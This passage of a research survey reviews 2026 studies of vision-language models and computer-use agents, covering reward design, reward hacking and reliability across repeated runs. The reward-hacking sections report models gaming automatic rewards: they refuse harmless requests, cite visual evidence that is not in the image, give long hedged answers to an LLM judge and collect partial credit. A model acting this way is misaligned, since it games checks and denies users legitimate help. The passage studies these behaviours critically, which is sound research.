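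In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) studied 18 VLMs, some trained to follow instructions and others to reason. They found that the models tended to reinforce an answer they had committed to early. If instruction-tuned models do this too, RL can't be the only cause of sensitivity to a false start.

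### Reward hacking from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Copying a caption to satisfy a judge is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without doing the intended task better. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied it in Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. Their main task was to answer harmless requests about images and refuse risky ones. They compared three automatic rewards:

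- The weakest scored the structure of the response and strongly favoured refusal, without checking the answer.
- The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer.
- The third added keywords for visual evidence and penalties for invented details.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which responses were hacks, such as refusing a harmless request or citing evidence that isn't in the image. The table gives the share of hacks on clear-cut requests.

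| Model size | Structure and refusal | Plus answer keywords | Plus visual keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but a poor reward still harmed the 32-billion-parameter model. With the weakest reward, the judge rated 54.9% of that model's responses worse than those from before RL. When the reward used answer keywords, the share was 26.4%, and average quality rose slightly. Ambiguous requests made hacking more common, up to 48.1% for the smallest model under the weakest reward.

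Visual keywords made things worse at every size, by 2.2 to 3.4 points. A model can earn this part of the reward by mentioning objects without using the image. When a VLM checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that whether visual evidence helps depends on how reliable the checker is. That is plausible, but the second comparison used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the checker. The same large VLM also seems to have given the reward and judged the result, which could favour the model trained on its judgements.

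The researchers also claim that RL creates new failures. They compare the overall share of hacks with the share among responses whose reward rose after RL:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\left(\text{hack after RL} \mid r_{\text{RL}} > r_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

In several settings, this newly rewarded failure rate was higher than the overall rate, so the gains in reward came disproportionately from hacks. But the formula doesn't account for whether the earlier SFT response was already a hack. The fall in average quality under the weakest reward is stronger evidence that RL made responses worse.

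### Rewarding an agent for checking its evidence

A reward can also target an intermediate step that can be checked against outside evidence, as VAPO does with claims about the image. *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to an agent that searches the web. For example, when the agent is asked how long the eggs of a bird in a picture take to hatch, it looks up the image, identifies the bird as a pied crow and runs a text search. After each search, it marks every result as useful (1) or not (0), then continues or answers.

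The agent is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on 5,000 questions. During training GPT-5, which has the correct answer, labels the useful search queries and results. The agent's reward is

$$r = (1 - \alpha)\, r_{\text{acc}}\, r_{\text{aware}}\, r_{\text{count}}\, r_{\text{query}}\, r_{\text{result}} + \alpha\, r_{\text{format}}.$$

$r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. $r_{\text{aware}}$ falls to 0.1 if the agent searches for something the untrained model already answered correctly, and $r_{\text{count}}$ is the share of its proposed queries that are distinct and usable. The next two factors measure agreement with GPT-5's labels, and $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required format, with weight $\alpha$. In one example, the agent answers correctly after a necessary search and its queries match the labels, but only three of four queries are usable and only one of three marks on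 the results is right. The product is $1 \times 1 \times \frac{3}{4} \times 1 \times \frac{1}{3} = 0.25$.

Sathish and colleagues multiply the reward factors because the agent exploited simpler designs. When they added the factors instead, the agent could collect partial credit for wrong answers. When a language model judged correctness, the agent gave long, hedged responses with several possible answers. A version rewarded for good queries, but not for avoiding needless searches, searched on about 98% of questions.

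The table compares the full method with an earlier RL method that the researchers strengthened. It gives accuracy, followed in brackets by the share of questions on which the agent searched. The last three benchmarks differ from the training data.

| Benchmark | Base model, always searching | Earlier RL method | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA | 51.6% | 56.4% (80.3%) | 65.3% (61.3%) |
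| InfoSeek | 53.7% | 55.1% (59.7%) | 64.7% (59.2%) |
| MMSearch | 52.2% | 53.8% (88.5%) | 60.3% (82.0%) |
| LiveVQA | 48.0% | 48.4% (76.2%) | 57.8% (48.6%) |
| SimpleVQA | 51.6% | 57.4% (42.5%) | 58.3% (27.0%) |

The agent became more accurate on all five while searching less, but it is less clear that it became better at using evidence. Relevant evidence was present for 37.0% of its wrong answers on FVQA and InfoSeek, compared with 30.1% for the earlier method. Since the agent made fewer errors overall, both figures correspond to about 13% of all questions. Missed searches fell from 12.6% to 2.7% of wrong answers, so much of the improvement may come from better decisions about when and what to search. Sathish and colleagues don't report whether an answer changes when a result that the agent marked as useful is removed or altered, which would test whether the answer depends on it.

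## Repeated attempts by computer-use agents and current frontier models

Most of the scores so far are averages over many tasks or questions. Someone who relies on an agent also needs to know whether a request that worked once will work again. Researchers measure this by running the same task several times, mostly with computer-use agents, which are GUI agents that operate a desktop computer.

### Success at least once and success every time

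Suppose an agent completes task $x$ with probability $p_x$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Averaged over all tasks, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds (pass@k) and the chance that all of them do (pass^k) are

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - (1 - p_x)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[p_x^k\right].$$

If $p_x$ is 0.9 for every task, four attempts in a row all succeed with probability $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, and ten in a row with probability 35%. But an agent can reach the same 90% average in other ways:

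| Ten tasks with an average of 90% | At least once in four | All four times |
|---|---|---|
| Each task succeeds 90% of the time | 99.99% | 66% |
| Eight always succeed, two succeed half the time | 98.75% | 81% |
| Nine always succeed, one never does | 90% | 90% |

With a 90% average, pass^4 can therefore be anywhere from 66% to 90%. In the first row, any task can fail on any attempt, but a second attempt usually succeeds. In the last row, the same task fails every time, so retrying it is pointless and the user soon learns to avoid it.

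Nobody knows $p_x$ exactly, so researchers run each task $n$ times and count the successes $c_x$. They then estimate pass^k as the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\binom{c_x}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

For a task with eight successes in ten runs, this gives an estimated probability of $56/120 \approx 47\%$ that three attempts all succeed. Cubing the observed 80% would give 51%, but that method overestimates the probability on average.

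### The same desktop task three times

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated 361 tasks from the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Their three main models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The table compares their results over three runs with what the average would imply if every task were equally hard.

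| Model | Average success | All three runs, if tasks were equally hard | All three runs, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

The measured rates are far higher than they would be if all tasks were equally difficult, so each agent nearly always completes many tasks and nearly always fails others. Claude's figures imply that it had mixed results on between 13.5% and 27% of tasks. Over ten runs, GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and 36% every time, so it succeeded only sometimes on 42% and never on 22%.

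Kim, Gu and colleagues found a similar concentration of errors in school maths problems whose numbers can be changed, with capable language models failing systematically on some of them. Tasks with mixed results also matter for training, because they are the ones GRPO can learn from.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues note that the best agents now complete more OSWorld tasks than the human testers did. Newer models have replaced all three in the table, so its averages probably understate what leading agents can do in late 2026.

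### Turning off the randomness

Random sampling is an obvious possible cause. A language model normally draws each word at random from its predicted probabilities, so two runs can diverge even on identical screens. To remove this randomness, the researchers made three open models always choose the most probable word. They also ran the models in a way that gives the same result whatever else the server is processing. In another test, the agent wrote one plan from the first screenshot and reused it in every run. The table shows the share of tasks completed in all three runs.

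| Model | Ordinary sampling | No random sampling | No random sampling, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Removing the randomness helped two models and hurt the third. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness also helps an agent adapt to small changes. An agent that always makes the same choice on the same screen could, for example, keep clicking a button that does nothing.

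Results still varied between runs even without sampling. UI-TARS-1.5 completed 29.0% of tasks on average, but completed only 20.5% of them in all three runs. Since the same input should then produce the same action, the differences most likely began outside the model, perhaps with a page that loaded more slowly.

The researchers tested sensitivity to such differences by altering the desktop without changing the tasks. They replaced the wallpaper and icons, resized the cursor, moved the dock from the left edge to the bottom or right, and changed the time zone. They combined one ordinary run with one run on each of two altered desktops. The share of tasks Claude completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a net loss of 20 tasks. GPT-5's share fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed.

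These changes are much milder than the interface noise that disrupted GPT-5.5 agents on web and phone tasks. Moving the dock could cause errors in an agent that relies on remembered positions, but the success rates don't isolate any effect of the dock from those of the other changes.

### Instructions with more than one reading

An agent can also fail because it interprets a request differently from the person who wrote the scoring script. When asked to make Times New Roman "the default font", GPT-5 changed the default for the open document, but the script checked the default for all new documents. Both readings are reasonable, and an agent that alternates between them will pass in some runs and fail in others.

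The researchers had GPT-5 rewrite every instruction to include the details that the script checked, such as file names and formats. They corrected 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because 20 had become impossible and 5 too easy. In a separate test with the original instructions, the agent could retry up to five times after a failure. Either it was told only that it had failed, or a language model playing the user explained what was wrong. The table shows the share of tasks completed in all three runs, counting a run as successful if any retry succeeded.

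| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Retries without an explanation | Retries with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, a clearer instruction helped about as much as five retries. Kimi gained much more from retries, which is consistent with it often making mistakes it could avoid on another attempt.

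Some of these gains have little to do with ambiguity. One original task asked for the addresses of five self-service machines, but its script accepted only three. The rewritten instruction fixed this fault in the benchmark by asking for three, and success went from none of three runs to all three. Another task was to add a researcher's details from Google Scholar to a spreadsheet. The rewritten version gave the address of his profile page, and success rose from 0% to 100%, partly because the agent no longer had to search for the page.

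The explanations after a failure sometimes revealed even more. In one task, Claude turned off "Dim screen when inactive" as instructed, but the script checked a different setting, which controls the inactivity timeout. The simulated user then named that setting and its required value. Few real users could do that, so the last column shows what an agent can achieve with an unusually well-informed user.

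### Learning from earlier runs

Even with a clear instruction, an agent may edit a file through the menus in one run and write a script in the next, and one method may be more likely to fail. To reduce this variation, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues had a language model compare successful and failed runs of the same task, then write a plan and a list of things to do and avoid. The agent received this advice in the next round, and the model revised it afterward. All the runs used the clarified instructions.

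| Model | No advice | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

The table again shows the share of tasks completed in all three runs. The researchers conclude that a major reason agents are unreliable is that they change strategies between runs. Kimi's results support this best. After one round, its average rose by only 1.2 points while its success in all three runs rose by 5.3, so it mainly became more consistent. GPT-5's average rose by 2.9 points in the same round, so it also became better at the tasks, and the advice may have helped by giving it information rather than by keeping its strategy the same.

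Claude got worse after the first round. The researchers suspect that this happened because Claude often works through code, whose effects don't appear on the screen, and that the model that wrote the advice therefore missed much of what had happened.

The three causes are hard to rank by size because the sampling tests used smaller open models than the other tests, and the advice was given in addition to the clarified instructions. For GPT-5, clarifying the instructions added 12.2 points and two rounds of advice added another 7.5, but some of the gain from clarification came from repairing the benchmark.

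None of these causes requires the agent to have memorised a pattern. An agent that changes the font for one document has used both the instruction and the screen, and a slow page can make an agent fail even if it reasons well. A memorised pattern can also produce very consistent results, as when models repeatedly gave the same wrong answers about altered images. Pass^k therefore isn't evidence for or against memorisation.

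### Consistency and robustness on a Mac

Repeating a task exactly and repeating it with small changes test different things. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, call the first property consistency and the second robustness. For $T$ tasks, with $\hat{p}_t$ as the observed success rate on task $t$, they define

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2, \qquad \text{robustness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy after the change}}{\text{accuracy before}},\, 1\right).$$

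A task scores 1 for consistency if the agent succeeds in all four runs, 0.25 if it succeeds in three, and 0 if it succeeds in two. It also scores 1 if the agent fails all four, so an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect consistency score. The robustness score compares two averages, so it would not reflect most of the flipped answers on restyled web pages.

*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two properties. It has 676 tasks in 25 Mac applications, built from 169 basic tasks in four variants each. The variants differ in details such as file names and dates, and in the wording of the instruction. The paper describes pass@4 and pass^4 as results of four attempts at a task, but the percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 169, so the "attempts" appear to be the four variants. An agent that fails one of them may have trouble with the new details or may have had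 an unlucky run.

The tests compared three kinds of software that let a model operate a computer. The simplest gives the model only screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. Agent S3 divides the work among components for planning, checking, coding and finding positions on the screen. OpenClaw runs on the Mac itself and also offers commands, scripts, web search and a library of ready-made instructions.

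| Software | Model | Average | At least one of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7% | 85.2% | 58.6% |
| OpenClaw | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.3% | 82.8% | 40.2% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 | 60.7% | 82.8% | 38.5% |
| Agent S3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.9% | 82.2% | 50.3% |
| Screenshots only | GPT-5.4 | 58.4% | 79.9% | 36.7% |
| Screenshots only | Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2% | 48.5% | 28.4% |
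| Screenshots only | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 9.8% | 18.3% | 3.6% |

Claude and GPT-5.4 completed nearly the same share of the basic tasks at least once on OpenClaw, but Claude completed all four variants of a task 20 percentage points more often. Claude still completed some variants but not others on 45 of the 169 basic tasks, and it failed every variant of another 25.

The software changed the ranking of the models. GPT-5.4 led Claude by 19 points with screenshots alone and trailed it by 13 on OpenClaw. Claude needed 27.1 steps per task with screenshots and 8.6 on OpenClaw, where one command can replace a series of clicks. Fewer steps leave fewer chances for an error, which may explain part of Claude's gain on OpenClaw.

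Fu and colleagues also checked their scoring scripts by inspecting every run of Claude on OpenClaw. They could more easily have missed a scoring error that affected only other combinations.

Failed tasks were often partly complete. For the 140 tasks that involve several applications, the benchmark scores intermediate results, such as whether a new calendar exists and whether it contains each of three events. GPT-5.4 with screenshots completed 48.6% of these tasks but achieved 64.1% of the intermediate results. Agents can get a small part of this credit without making progress, because some checks only confirm that they left other files alone. One model that completed no tasks still scored 4.9% on intermediate results.

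### Tasks without a ready-made recipe

OpenClaw's recipes, called skills, are written instructions for particular jobs, such as editing Apple Notes with a command-line tool. The agent reads them during the task, so they are not memorised patterns in the model. But as with memorised patterns, an agent that does well with a recipe may not cope without one. Fu and colleagues compared tasks that a recipe covers with tasks that none does. Each cell gives average success on tasks with a recipe available in OpenClaw, then on tasks without one.

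| Model | OpenClaw | Agent S3 | Screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.4% / 45.6% | 84.3% / 48.8% | 55.9% / 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% / 43.1% | 70.2% / 37.5% | 50.5% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% / 33.8% | 72.6% / 41.9% | 67.6% / 45.6% |

Claude's success on OpenClaw falls by almost half on tasks without a recipe. Most of that fall must be because those tasks are harder, since Claude's success also drops by 35.5 points on Agent S3, which doesn't use the recipes. The gap between OpenClaw and Agent S3 is a better measure of the recipes' effect. With Claude, OpenClaw is 5.1 points ahead on tasks with a recipe and about 3 behind on tasks without one. With GPT-5.4 it goes from 5.3 ahead to 8.1 behind, while with Gemini it stays ahead on both kinds of task.

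Even without recipes, OpenClaw still beats screenshots alone by more than 29 points with Claude and Gemini, so its other tools must help these models. Fu and colleagues stress that OpenClaw does worse than screenshots alone for five of the eight models they compared. Two of those five scored 0% on OpenClaw because they couldn't produce its command format, a problem unrelated to recipes.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that an agent using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard has since passed GPT-5.4's 58.4%. It averaged 69.2% on the same 676 tasks, though on real Mac minis instead of virtual ones. The official scoring gave no credit for 12 of the 44 system tasks, all in the Clock app. The agent's 72.7% on system tasks equals 32 successes, so it completed every system task that could earn credit. It did worst on tasks that span several applications, at 58.6%.

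### Simple questions for the models of late 2026

The newest evidence on repeated attempts covers models that answer questions instead of operating a computer. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, some with images. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows several coffee mugs, and the model must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign, and the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

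The five best models got 96–98% of individual answers right, and each solved every family at least once. They were consistently right across the whole family for 85.8% of families on average, and the best model achieved this for 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

To pass a family, a model appears to need several correct answers to each variant. If it needed only one answer per variant, a model with at most 4% of its answers wrong could fail at most 16% of families, yet one of the top five models failed 19.5%. With four attempts at each of four variants, a model gives 16 answers per family. A model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would then pass only $0.97^{16} \approx 61\%$ of families. The actual pass rates are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated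 in a minority of families, as the desktop agents' failures were in certain tasks.

Kelly and colleagues selected for failure, so these figures don't represent simple questions in general. They kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They also required that the question be easy to explain and that a failure look absurd. They made the selection in May and June 2026, so it disadvantages the five models they used more than it disadvantages those models' successors. In its launch announcement, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress by frontier models over the past six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

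Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many prompts have images, but extra reasoning also helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Jin and colleagues found a similar pattern with older models. Visual forgetting during long reasoning could contribute to this gap, but a model that misreads the picture at the start would also gain little from longer reasoning.

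Weak perception is still a different fault from memorisation. A dog's usual four legs make "four" the likely wrong answer when a picture shows another number, whereas a mug without steam doesn't suggest any particular wrong number. The benchmark also doesn't compare wrong answers with answers based on prior knowledge. Kelly and colleagues limited it to single answers so that the results would reflect the model and not the software around it. A computer-use agent needs many correct readings in a row, but it can also take another screenshot and correct a mistake, so its success rate can't be calculated from these scores.
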